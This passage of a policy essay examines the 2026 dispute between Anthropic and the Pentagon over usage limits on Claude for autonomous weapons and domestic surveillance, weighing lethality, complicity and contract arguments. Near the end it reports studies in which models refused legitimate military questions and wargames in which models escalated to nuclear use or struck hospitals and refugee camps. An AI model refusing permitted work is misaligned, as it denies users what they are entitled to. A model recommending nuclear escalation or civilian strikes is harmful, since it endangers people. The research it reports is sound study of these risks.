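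Thompson does not want Anthropic destroyed, and he says that the models of early 2026 were obviously not powerful enough to rival the military. His argument rests on where he and Amodei think AI is heading. It is a reason to settle who is in charge before models become that powerful, but it does little to show whether two limits on a weaker model were intolerable in the contract the parties were negotiating at the time.

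Wiblin replies that Thompson confuses what is predictable with what is acceptable. Powerful states may well destroy companies that defy them, but that does not make it right, and people who stop objecting to abuses because they expected them make further abuses easier. Thompson does mix the two. He predicts that the government will not tolerate an independent power, but he also writes that it would be wrong for an unelected executive to hold such power, which is Luckey's argument from authority.

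Wiblin also doubts that fear of a rival power explains what the government did. If the government had just concluded that companies were building private nuclear weapons, he argues, it would worry about the whole industry, including OpenAI and xAI, and about designs leaking to China. It would probably ask Congress for new powers. Instead, the Trump administration punished one company for refusing its contract terms. This is decent evidence about the government's motives, but it does not refute Thompson's argument, since he could have found a good reason for the government to act even if nobody at the Pentagon had it in mind.

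The economics writer Noah Smith supplies some of the missing justification in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He argues that a state needs a monopoly on the use of force to make laws, defend the country and keep people safe. That is why Americans may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. Many people in the industry expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon. Smith sees a company's demand for full control over such a system as a demand for a private nuclear weapon, which no state can be expected to allow. He is a friend of Amodei's and dislikes Hegseth's style, but he thinks Thompson's argument has to win.

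Smith's premise is plausible. A government that cannot defeat a private army cannot protect anyone's rights, including those of companies. But the premise is about who may possess a weapon, and the dispute was about the terms of a sale. Anthropic was not asking for full control over the military's use of AI. If it had signed an "any lawful use" clause, it would still have had its model, researchers and plans for stronger models, just as OpenAI, Google and xAI kept theirs after accepting similar terms. If these companies are becoming rivals to the state, the clause does almost nothing to prevent it, and the developers that signed are as much of a danger as Anthropic.

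Thompson might answer that a willingness to set terms for the military is an early sign of a rival power, and that the state has to respond while it still can. But Anthropic also offered to leave and help its replacement take over. A company that wanted to use the Pentagon's dependence as leverage would have resisted being replaced.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests a different remedy, which is legislation. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave the government ownership of the material that bombs are made from and put a civilian commission in charge of the programme, rather than leaving nuclear weapons to contracts between the army and manufacturers. Thompson himself writes that AI surveillance should be dealt with through new laws and stronger oversight, and Smith's title is a call for regulation. Even before the designation, Rozenshtein (2026) complained in *Congress—Not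 the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that the rules for military AI were being set through ad hoc haggling.

People who disagree about Anthropic often agree on this point, though they want different laws. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) recommends legal restrictions on military uses that the public finds unacceptable, along with stronger legal protections around government procurement. Wildeford wants Congress to set reliability standards, require incident reports and limit AI surveillance by statute. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that the executive branch get congressional approval before deploying advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Several members of Congress have introduced bills, but an argument for legislation does not settle what a company may do before a law passes.

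The Pentagon's position is that, until Congress acts, existing law is the democratic answer and no company has the right to add to it. This has some merit, since Hegseth, unlike Amodei, answers to an elected president. But Congress did not enact "any lawful use" either, and Hegseth ordered it in a memo. His authority covers what the Pentagon buys and on what terms, so he could refuse Anthropic's limits and buy elsewhere. Showing that Anthropic had to sell without those limits takes a further argument, and neither Thompson nor Smith gives one that fits the model Anthropic was selling.

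### The surveillance limit as a test

The Pentagon demanded, in the same words, that Anthropic drop its limits on both autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. If lethality explained its position, one would expect it to object more to the weapons limit, since surveillance kills nobody. In Pirate Wires, Michael argued against the surveillance limit without mentioning force. He said AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale, so he saw no sense in forbidding the Pentagon to use such data. He added that domestic surveillance was not the Pentagon's business anyway. The official who spoke to Albergotti said the dispute had "nothing to do with" surveillance or autonomous weapons. Amuse on X also calls both limits red herrings and objects to any private veto over lawful military use.

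The argument from authority explains both demands, because each limit goes beyond what Congress has enacted. The argument from dependence explains the demand about weapons better than the one about surveillance, because nobody in the dispute has described an emergency that would require the Pentagon to compile files on Americans within 90 seconds. A vague surveillance limit could still cause problems, for example if an intelligence analyst hesitates over foreign records that include some Americans, but that is a reason to write the limit more clearly.

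This test is somewhat unfair to Conclusion A, which is a rule about products and so predicts that the Pentagon would reject both limits on the same model. A better test is whether the Pentagon demands less when it buys something less lethal, and it does not seem to. Hegseth's January memo requires "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services, with no exception for scheduling or paperwork. The demand on Anthropic also arose over the staff-wide GenAI.mil platform, when Claude was already in use on classified networks with both limits in place. If the Pentagon were applying a lethality rule, it would more likely have started with the classified work.

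The reasons officials gave for the designation support the same conclusion. In his memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown because the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for what he called an approval role in operations, become hostile in the press, and questioned the use of its technology during active operations. None of these reasons concerns how much damage Claude could do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that when the designation under a second statute came before a federal appeals court in May, the two judges who would later form the majority stressed how unpredictable AI models are and how little the government trusted the vendor. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that they upheld that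 designation in September because they found that the Pentagon had sufficient reason to see a security risk in the continued integration of Claude.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official for AI policy, also thinks the dispute was about trust. In a comment reprinted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic digs in on maintaining guardrails*, he said that Anthropic did not trust the Pentagon to use the technology appropriately, and the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic to let it use the technology whenever it needed to. A government's trust in a company can be entirely unrelated to how lethal the product is. It may buy bombs without hesitation from a company it trusts and refuse to buy word-processing software from one it does not.

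### What lethality could still add

It is often false that the developer of a deadlier product takes a larger part of the military's decisions when it sets a limit (premise A3). Suppose the only company that makes an army's field radios forbids their use in a certain country, and one of the five companies that make the army's bombs forbids the use of its bombs there. The army can still bomb the country with the other four companies' products, but it may not be able to fight there without radios. The radio maker has taken far more of the decision, because of what its limit forbids and how hard its product is to replace.

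Lethality could also matter because it makes the decision graver, even when the developer's part in it is no larger. Most people would mind a company influencing whom the army kills more than what it eats, and they would want someone accountable to voters to decide whom it kills. This is the most plausible remaining part of A3, and it gives the Pentagon a better reason to refuse limits on weapons than on catering software. But it does not show that a company must not offer a deadly product on limited terms, since officials can turn the offer down.

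Public decisions can be grave even when they don't involve killing. Voters, legislatures and courts should also decide whether a government may assemble a file on every citizen's movements and opinions, and a mistake could be very hard to reverse. Luckey applies his argument to surveillance systems as well as autonomous weapons. If he is right to treat them alike, a company that sells only surveillance software should have as little say over its use as a company that sells missiles.

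## The argument that a deadlier product gives its maker more reason to set limits

A company has more reason to care how a buyer uses its product when that product can kill. Some people therefore reverse the lethality rule, arguing that a deadlier product gives its developer a stronger claim to limit its use.

Supporters of this argument can point out that mistakes are more serious when they kill people, that the developer knows the product's faults, and that a company shares responsibility for harm it could foresee. These are reasons for a company to want a limit. The buyer may have good reasons to refuse one, so supporters need a further argument to show that the company has a right to it.

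### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons comes closest in the dispute to the reversed rule. In emails that the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarises, Amodei told Michael that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic made the same point in its February statement, but it also called partly autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and accepted that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". A reliable enough successor to Claude would therefore remove most of the objection. Anthropic also said in the statement that such weapons need oversight and guardrails which "don't exist today", and that concern could remain even if the models improved.

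Anthropic defended the surveillance limit mainly on political grounds, calling mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. But the court record contains another reason for the limit, that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". A mistake like that could do serious damage without killing anyone, so the worry about unreliable models applies to nonlethal uses too.

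Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That explains why it would rather lose a customer than give way, but it gives the customer no reason to accept the limits. It also has nothing to do with how lethal the product is, since a truck maker founded by pacifists could say the same about limits on the use of its trucks. Among Anthropic's stated reasons, only the argument about grave mistakes clearly gets stronger as the product gets deadlier.

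### Mistakes, and who knows about them

A model may misread invoices as often as it misidentifies pickup trucks. An office can correct an invoice later, but a strike on the wrong truck can kill people, which can't be undone. An error rate that is acceptable in an office may therefore be far too high for a weapon.

However, banning the model would not end battlefield mistakes, because somebody or something else will do the job. Suppose that tired soldiers misidentify 3 targets in 100 and a model misidentifies 2. Banning the model would then lead to more deaths, and the deadlier the weapon, the more deaths there would be. In its statement, Anthropic does compare the models with trained troops, whose judgment it considers better. That may well be right for now, but the answer could vary by task, and only testing can settle it.

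The developer clearly knows more about the model's faults at first, since it trained the model and has studied how it fails. This advantage probably shrinks after delivery. According to the district court, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before the military uses it, giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its behaviour with human responses. Anthropic does not supervise these tests and cannot see what the military later asks the model. After a year of use, the Pentagon could easily know more than Anthropic about how Claude fails at military work.

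A developer's knowledge doesn't increase with lethality either. Anthropic knows Claude's general weaknesses equally well whether the customer is planning fuel deliveries or air strikes, although the knowledge matters more when lives depend on it. The obvious step is for the developer to disclose the weaknesses, which may also protect it in court, and let the buyer decide. A ban works better than a warning mainly when the warning won't reach the people who need it, or when the buyer has reasons to ignore it. A warning might well fail to reach those people on a platform open to three million staff, but the Pentagon could deal with that by issuing the ban itself.

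### Responsibility for what the buyer does

A company may also want a limit to avoid taking part in a wrong. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that an accomplice's blame depends partly on how bad the wrong is, how much the accomplice contributes and how far the accomplice acts knowingly and by choice. A deadlier product can increase the blame by making the wrong worse, but only if there is a wrong. If an army uses a missile only in justified self-defence, the missile's maker is not an accomplice to any wrong, however many attackers it kills.

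The doctrine of cooperation with evil in Catholic moral theology is similar. It holds that a person may knowingly contribute to someone else's wrongdoing, without intending it, if the reason for helping is serious enough, and that a graver wrong requires a more serious reason. A company that partly distrusts an army could conclude that it may sell the army trucks but not weapons.

Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), a group of 14 scholars, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the federal appeals court. They argue that a lawful use can still be wrong. In their view, a just act of war requires a human to judge, in each case, whether the force is proportionate and who is a noncombatant. They call these judgments "prudential—not mere pattern matching", so an autonomous weapon could never meet their standard, however accurate it became. They acknowledge that this is stricter than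 Anthropic's position.

This argument does not depend on how many people a weapon kills. A drone that picks out and kills one enemy soldier fails the test, while an artillery barrage that kills hundreds may pass if an officer has judged it properly. It is less clear why the judgment has to come so late, since an officer who sends a drone into a stretch of sea containing only enemy warships has also judged a particular case. On surveillance, the theologians appeal to human dignity and to subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest competent body should make a decision, and neither depends on lethality.

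IHRB applies the idea of complicity to companies, arguing that a system which helps to prioritise targets or interpret surveillance data "becomes part of the chain that leads to military action". It points to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should look for harms linked to their operations and address them. These principles are not legally binding, but they come close to an official version of the reversed rule. A company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe, and severity depends partly on whether anyone can undo the damage. The principles call for more care from the company but do not give it control over its customer. IHRB also criticises Anthropic for presenting its commitments as the values of its leadership, since a limit based on a chief executive's convictions may not survive when someone else takes over.

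In *Designed to Kill* (2012), John Forge argues that weapons research is wrong because it aims to provide the means to harm people, and because researchers cannot know who will later use their designs. A usage limit addresses only part of this objection, since it binds the present buyer, and a design can outlast both the contract and the government that signed it. The usual reply is that a country with a right to defend itself needs someone to arm it.

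A different objection is that responsibility passes to the lawful user. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré hold that a person's free, deliberate and informed act usually breaks the causal link between an earlier contributor and the harm. A general who orders a lawful strike knows the facts, has the authority and is free to choose, so on this view the general, not the software company, is responsible for the strike. An interviewee from a large AI firm expressed the same idea to Bowne, saying the firm could help with machine learning for a drone, but if the military wanted to add a certain computer vision model, "that's up to you".

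The objection is partly right, because a company that sells to a lawful army is not responsible for every bad order the army's officers give. But one person's responsibility for a harm does not remove another's. A getaway driver is guilty even though the robbers freely chose to rob the bank, and a supplier who knows that the buyer plans something wrong is in a similar position. The objection also depends on someone making an informed choice close to the harm. An officer who approves a strike on a particular building makes such a choice, but one who releases a drone to find its own targets chooses the area and the time but not the people, and may not know how often the model is wrong. Responsibility therefore passes to the user less completely with autonomous weapons, which gives Anthropic a reason for its limit that doesn't depend on how many people such weapons kill.

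Anthropic lets the military use Claude to propose targets for human approval, so it plays some part in killing. IHRB thinks Anthropic should publicly explain how the military used its systems in the war with Iran and what safeguards were in place.

Avoiding complicity is also a reason for a company to leave if the buyer rejects its limit, and Anthropic offered to do so. If the company won't take part and the buyer won't accept its terms, both may be acting reasonably when they part, and neither has gained control over the other.

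### What developers and the public think

Bowne's doctoral thesis provides some evidence about how other AI companies see lethal uses. He finished it in February 2023, shortly before Anthropic released Claude, and it covers why commercial AI firms do or do not sell to the Pentagon. He invited 370 US firms to take a survey, which 111 completed, and then interviewed people from 15 of them.

Most interviewees saw ethics as a spectrum from commercial applications to lethal effects, and their concern rose towards the lethal end. Several said that human control over the system would reduce the concern. Others, from start-ups, would not be comfortable supplying technology for lethal use even with a human in control. No interviewee called the ethics of military use an absolute "deal breaker" for their firm, though one used the phrase for a contract clause that would have given the government unlimited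 rights to the firm's intellectual property.

In the survey, about 65% of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with the Pentagon using their product for lethal purposes, 11% were uncomfortable and 25% were neutral. About 76% at least somewhat trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically. The lower figure for lethal use fits what the interviewees said, although the two questions differ and the gap is modest.

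Bowne warns that his results describe only his sample. The participants were volunteers, and a quarter of the firms earned at least 70% of their revenue from Pentagon contracts. Bowne was also serving in the armed forces, and some participants had looked at his LinkedIn profile, so they may have been polite about his employer. More importantly, he asked whether firms would sell for lethal use, not whether they would want to attach conditions. The study supports the claim that lethality worries developers, but it offers little evidence on whether they think it entitles them to control how their products are used. Part of the worry was commercial, since one interviewee expected a firm whose AI had a lethal use to lose access to the commercial market.

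Four American polls from February and March 2026 asked about limits like Anthropic's. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted for a technology think tank, and Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed adults. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed registered voters, and a poll published by the advocacy group Demand Progress (2026) surveyed likely voters.

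| Poll | Sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 February | 1,976 adults | May AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or must they give the military full access? | May restrict 53%, full access 29% |
| Morning Consult, 6–8 March | 2,200 adults | What should the government do if a company refuses to allow those two uses? | Negotiate limits or safeguards 41%, require the uses 12%, ban the company from US business 16%, not sure 31% |
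| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if a company does not want the military to use its AI for certain purposes? | Company decides 42%, compromise 23%, military may use any important US technology 17% |
| Demand Progress, 6–8 March | 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access? | No for military operations 53%, no for analysing Americans' personal data 66% |

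In all four polls, only a minority chose to make companies allow every use. Support for a company's right to decide is harder to measure because it depends on the wording. In the February survey, 67% said that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits even if the government disagrees, but only 53% would let AI companies restrict their products when the alternative was full military access. Some people apparently think companies should set limits but the military should be able to override them. The March Morning Consult poll did not include the option of the Pentagon buying from another company, which many people on both sides say it should have done. The group behind that poll was also not neutral. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which announced the results, mentions that the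 group's vice president of policy had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation.

Many of these opinions are probably not very firm, since 56% of respondents in the February survey had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Some respondents may also have been judging the administration more than the principle, since Change Research found that 78% of Democrats sided with Anthropic and 62% of Republicans with Hegseth.

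The polls give little support to either lethality rule. In the Demand Progress poll, opposition to compelling companies was 13 points higher for data analysis than for military operations, even though data analysis is not lethal. In the February survey, 54% were very concerned about weapons that pick their own targets, and about as many (53%) were very concerned about mass surveillance. One Republican who sided against Anthropic told Change Research that its position was like a fork company forbidding customers to use forks right-handed, an objection that applies to usage limits on any product, however harmless. A better test would ask some people about missiles and others about planning software, but none of the four polls did this.

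### When a ban does more good than harm

A small model can separate the effect of lethality from everything else. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Take one category of use, such as letting drones choose their own targets. A share *w* of the uses is wrongful, through error or bad intent, and each wrongful use does harm *hL*, where *L* is the product's lethality. Each of the other uses brings a benefit *bL*, since a deadlier weapon also does more for an army that uses it rightly. A ban prevents the harm and gives up the benefit, so it helps if

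*whL* > (1 − *w*)*bL*.

*L* appears on both sides and cancels. Let *h* be 10 and *b* be 1, so that a wrongful use does ten times as much harm as a rightful use does good. If 5% of uses are wrongful, the ban prevents 0.5 units of harm per use and gives up 0.95 units of benefit, so it fails. If 20% are wrongful, it prevents 2 units and gives up 0.8, so it helps. Making the product a hundred times deadlier multiplies all four figures by a hundred and changes neither answer. The tipping point is a wrongful share of 1 in 11, or about 9%, at any level of lethality. (The Catholic theologians would say that every autonomous attack is wrongful. In that case *w* is 1, and a ban always helps.)

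A wrong decision loses more when the product is deadlier. In the 5% case, a ban loses 0.45*L* per use, and in the 20% case, failing to ban loses 1.2*L*. If the parties thought the two cases equally likely, they should choose the ban, which would gain 0.375*L* per use on average. If they could find out the true share first, they would ban only in the 20% case and gain 0.6*L* on average. The information is worth the difference, 0.225*L*, so a deadlier product justifies spending more on testing by whoever can do it well. This doesn't favour either the developer or the buyer.

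The result also depends on how broadly the parties draw the category. Suppose half of all autonomous uses are to shoot down incoming missiles, and 2% of these are wrongful. The other half are to hunt people in cities, and 30% of these are wrongful. A ban on all autonomous uses gains an average of 0.76*L per use, while a ban on the hunts alone gains 1.15*L because it still allows missile defence.

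*L* cancels only because harm and benefit grow at the same rate. If one of them grows as the square of lethality, the answer changes as follows.

| Wrongful share | Both grow with *L* | Harm grows as *L*² | Benefit grows as *L*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Ban fails at any *L* | Ban helps if *L* is above 1.9 | Ban helps only if *L* is below about 0.53 |
| 20% | Ban helps at any *L* | Ban helps if *L* is above 0.4 | Ban helps only if *L* is below 2.5 |

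If harm grows faster than benefit as a product becomes deadlier, the reversed rule is correct and deadlier products need more limits. If benefit grows faster, they need fewer, which would support Argument A.

Harm could grow faster than benefit because extra destruction often has little military value. Once a bomb is big enough to destroy a bridge, making it ten times bigger gains the army little but kills many more people nearby. A wrongful strike with a very destructive weapon is also more likely to start a larger war. And if thousands of drones run the same model, one fault can affect them all at once. Benefit could grow faster if a weapon is frightening enough to deter an attack, or if a defence system saves a whole city by stopping one missile. These effects vary so much from weapon to weapon that neither lethality rule is likely to hold in general.

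Another assumption in the model is that a ban stops the forbidden uses. If the army switches to a rival's product, the ban prevents little of the harm or the benefit. It could even make things worse if the rival's product makes more mistakes.

### Who decides the uses that nobody foresaw

The model leaves out who should decide. Two parties can estimate the wrongful share for the uses they foresee and write the results into a contract, but other uses will come up after they sign. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) studies who should hold residual control rights, which are the rights to decide what happens to an asset in circumstances the contract does not cover. The asset's owner normally holds them.

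The main example is a prison manager who can look for ways to improve the prison or make it cheaper to run. If the government owns the prison, the manager needs official approval for every change and gets only part of the reward for a good idea. A private owner has more reason to innovate, but can also cut costs without asking, and will usually cut too much because the owner keeps the savings while prisoners and the public suffer the damage. Private provision works well when a contract can protect quality or when innovation matters a lot. The government should do the job itself when cost-cutting could do serious damage that no contract can rule out.

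When Hart and colleagues apply this to force, they do not use lethality to decide what should be private. They favour private production of weapons, because the government can specify how a weapon must perform and because innovation matters so much in weapons design. But they argue against private maximum-security prisons where limiting force against prisoners is an important aim, since it is hard to specify in advance when a guard may use it. They also argue against private armed forces. Their extreme case is a company that owns the country's nuclear weapons under an incomplete contract. In an emergency, the company could withhold the weapons until the government paid. A government that suspects a general of treason can fire him at once, but it would have to wait for the company to clearly break the contract, and by then it might be too late. On this account, a private company may build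 a missile, but the armed forces should own it.

The wording of the contract determines who decides the cases that nobody foresaw. The buyer decides them if the contract forbids certain uses and permits everything else, while the developer decides them if it permits certain uses and forbids everything else. Anthropic's final position was to forbid two uses, which left nearly all of these decisions to the Pentagon. But the real-time call that Michael described would have given Anthropic the right to decide in an unforeseen emergency, when the Pentagon had no time to bargain. This is a smaller version of the problem with private nuclear weapons, and a deadlier emergency would make it worse because the developer could demand more. Lethality is therefore a reason to give the developer less control, but only over exceptions that need its consent.

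Hart and colleagues first assume that the government perfectly represents society, then relax this assumption mainly to allow for corruption and patronage. Anthropic's surveillance limit is meant to address a different failure, in which a government uses a new capability against its own citizens. If that is a real possibility, leaving every unforeseen decision to the government is risky. The public does not seem to trust either side with such decisions. When the February Morning Consult survey asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions, 14% chose the military, 14% chose AI companies, and 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics review board. Neither an "any lawful use" clause nor Anthropic's two limits would give such a board a role.

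## Whether software differs from a weapon in ways that matter

According to Argument B, the rule that keeps missile makers out of military decisions does not apply to the developer of a general-purpose model. That conclusion holds only if the two products differ in a way that bears on who should decide how they are used. Missiles and software differ in weight, for example, but nobody thinks that affects a maker's rights. The comparison also has to be with the weapons armies buy now, which run on software too. The F-35 fighter relies on more than eight million lines of code.

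### Five claimed differences

People on both sides of the dispute point to at least five ways in which a model is unlike a weapon.

| Claimed difference | Do modern weapons share it? | Bearing on a developer's limits |
|---|---|---|
| A model has many uses | Some do, such as helicopters and reusable drones | Makes limits cheaper for the buyer but harder to write |
| The developer licenses a model and does not sell it | Partly, since weapons contain licensed software | Neutral |
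| Nobody can fully specify or test a model's behaviour | Yes, if they use trained networks to recognise targets | Supports caution, but neutral on who decides |
| A model may refuse a task | They have safety locks, but with known conditions | Counts against trained refusals, not against written limits |
| Training puts the maker's judgments into a model | Yes, though the buyer can usually read or set them | Counts slightly against more control for the developer |

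An army can use a model for thousands of tasks and a missile for very few. A usage limit on a model therefore takes less away from the buyer, since an army that gives up two uses of Claude keeps nearly everything it paid for. But the developer can't foresee all those tasks, so its limit may prohibit some it would have allowed. The difference also depends on how general a product is, not on whether it is software. A helicopter can carry wounded civilians or a raiding party, while the guidance program in a missile has a single use. And if a ban on autonomous weapons takes a decision away from public officials, the model's other uses don't change that.

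Software companies usually license their products, so the company still owns the program and the customer may use it on certain conditions. An army that buys a missile owns it, and the law gives sellers little control over goods they have sold. In 2017 the US Supreme Court held that a printer company could not use its patents to control what customers did with toner cartridges they had bought. This difference explains why usage policies are normal for software and seem odd for missiles, but it doesn't justify the policies, because the parties choose the legal arrangement. A missile maker could write a limit into the sales contract, and a software company could sell an army unrestricted rights.

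The third difference, which matters most, is that nobody writes out how a language model should behave in each case. Engineers who write a missile's guidance program can state what it should do with each sensor reading and check the code against that statement. A language model's developer trains it on a huge body of text and then tests how it responds, but can try only a tiny fraction of the requests users might make. Faults are also hard to repair. According to evidence that the government did not rebut in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it. These problems are a reason to keep models away from tasks where one bad answer can kill, but they don't show who should make that decision. Some weapons have the same problems because they use trained networks to recognise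 targets.

A language model may also refuse to help. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, who work for a military AI company, put 221 questions written by US Army veterans to 31 public models. Outright refusal rates ranged from 26% to 98%, although the veterans had deliberately written questions that a model might treat as unsafe. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of models on military rules, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Llama model refused legitimate questions about when crews may fire, apparently because of words such as "engage". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 refused almost nothing. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a federal appeals court, says that the company's models for national security customers have different guardrails and handle classified material that the ordinary versions may refuse.

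Weapons also have built-in limits. A missile, for example, usually won't arm until it is a safe distance from the aircraft that fired it. The air force knows that distance, but a model's trained refusals have no clear boundary and can block tasks that the usage policy allows. A military has good reason to object to refusals it can't anticipate, though that reason doesn't apply to a limit that both parties can read in a contract.

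Finally, training puts some of the developer's judgments into a model, such as which sources to treat as credible and how much risk to recommend. Amuse on X accepts this but replies that "all systems encode assumptions", so accountable officials need the final say. Weapons do encode assumptions, since somebody had to decide how certain a missile-defence system must be before it fires, and a badly chosen threshold can make it shoot down a friendly aircraft. But an army can usually read or set such a threshold, which it can't do with a judgment spread across billions of numbers in a model.

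The developer already has some influence that nobody voted for, which probably counts against giving it more control. But an "any lawful use" clause does not remove that influence. The developer's judgments remain in the training, where officials can't read them, and the clause deletes only the two that Anthropic had put in writing.

Claude is not a weapon in the way that a missile is, so premise B1 is true. But none of the five differences changes the fact that a developer's limit narrows what armed forces may do with the product. Argument B therefore depends on B2, the claim that a stated limit does not change who makes military decisions. That claim applies to missile makers as much as to software companies.

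### Capability limits and policy limits

The line between a policy limit and a capability limit (something a product cannot do, or cannot do reliably) is less clear in real products than in Ball's fighter jet example.

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. Engineers calculate these limits and test pilots confirm them, but the limits are physical. A wing under too much load will bend or break whatever the contract says. The operator can still exceed the normal limit. The flight computer of the F/A-18, a US Navy fighter, ordinarily stops the pilot from pulling more than about 7.5 times the force of gravity, but a pilot who is about to hit the ground can press a switch to get about a third more. The pilot doesn't need the manufacturer's permission to do this, though the aircraft may need an inspection afterwards.

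A drug's approved uses are less like a physical limit. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for particular conditions after reviewing evidence from trials. The approval reflects what the company has demonstrated, and the drug may well work for more than that. Doctors may legally take a considered risk and prescribe it for other conditions, and they often do, but the company generally may not advertise those uses.

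Anthropic said it banned autonomous targeting because Claude was not ready for the job, much as a drug company might say it had run no trials for a certain disease. But a doctor may prescribe a drug beyond its label and a pilot may press the switch, while the contract did not let the Pentagon override the ban. The ban was therefore a policy limit justified mainly by a capability limit.

### Two meanings of "not reliable enough"

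A developer that says its model "is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons" may be making a factual claim about the product. Anyone with the right equipment could then test the claim, and the buyer could decide that the risk was worth taking. If a later model passed the tests, the developer would need another reason to keep the limit.

The same sentence can also be read as a decision that nobody may use the model this way until the developer is satisfied. On this reading, the Pentagon would still need the developer's permission even after the model improved, which is what Hegseth meant by a veto.

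Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons can be read as a report about its product or as a decision about the product's use. Parts of its position fit each reading, since it offered to help make the weapons more reliable but also objected that oversight was missing. The difference soon mattered in practice because models improve quickly. Anthropic would have to check a report again for each new model, but it could carry over a decision. Amodei sent Michael a detailed defence of the proposed guardrails on 15 January 2026, and on 7 April Anthropic publicly announced a project built around a new model, Mythos.

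A contract could settle the matter by naming a test and a pass mark, with the limit lapsing once the model passed. To be 95% confident that a model makes fewer than 1 serious error in 1,000 decisions, testers would need about 3,000 trials in a row without one, because a model that averaged 1 error in 1,000 would get through 3,000 trials without an error only about 5% of the time. For 1 error in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 trials. The trials would also have to resemble the battlefield, where an enemy will be trying to create conditions that the test didn't cover.

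### What experiments with language models have found

Most published experiments put language models in the role of a national leader or an adviser. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes early wargames in which all five models were prone to escalate suddenly, even to using nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, but researchers have since tested newer ones.

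In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to recommend a course of action in 151 nuclear policy scenarios. They varied the country and the wording, gave each version to every model five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. The researchers work at a Washington think tank and at Scale AI, which also builds planning software for the Pentagon.

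In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and Claude never recommended use. The models' inconsistency is more relevant here. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not others. Consistency also does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios but recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

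The average rate of nuclear options also differed by country, at 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to score the models against, and no human experts took the same test, so their study can't show that models are less reliable than officers. Officers might also contradict themselves if asked the same question five times.

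Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from a ladder of 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 did so in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up.

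These figures come from only 21 games, and the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the scenario may explain part of the change. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened because the game randomly made a move more extreme than the one GPT-5.2 had chosen. The games also had winners, which may have encouraged the models to play for victory.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, but it used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games. Part of the gap arises because the games lasted about 16 turns on average, and the model could use nuclear weapons on any turn. But a 2% chance on each of 16 turns would lead to nuclear use in only about 28% of games. A tester who relied on single questions would therefore have badly underestimated how likely the model was to use nuclear weapons in a long crisis.

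The experiment closest to targeting is older. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The model struck at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in about two-thirds of the Llama runs, a third of the GPT-4o runs and a sixth of the Gemini runs. These strikes were a small share of the actions available, since each run had six countries taking up to three actions on each of 14 turns, for a maximum of 252. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run, about 1.4% of that maximum, and Gemini averaged 0.90, about 0.4%. The menu also listed civilian targets as options, which a real targeting system presumably would not. Still, an army that made even 0.4% of its moves against hospitals and refugee camps would be committing war crimes regularly.

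Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The differences between models in all three studies support this conclusion and are the best evidence that developers' choices affect what a model recommends.

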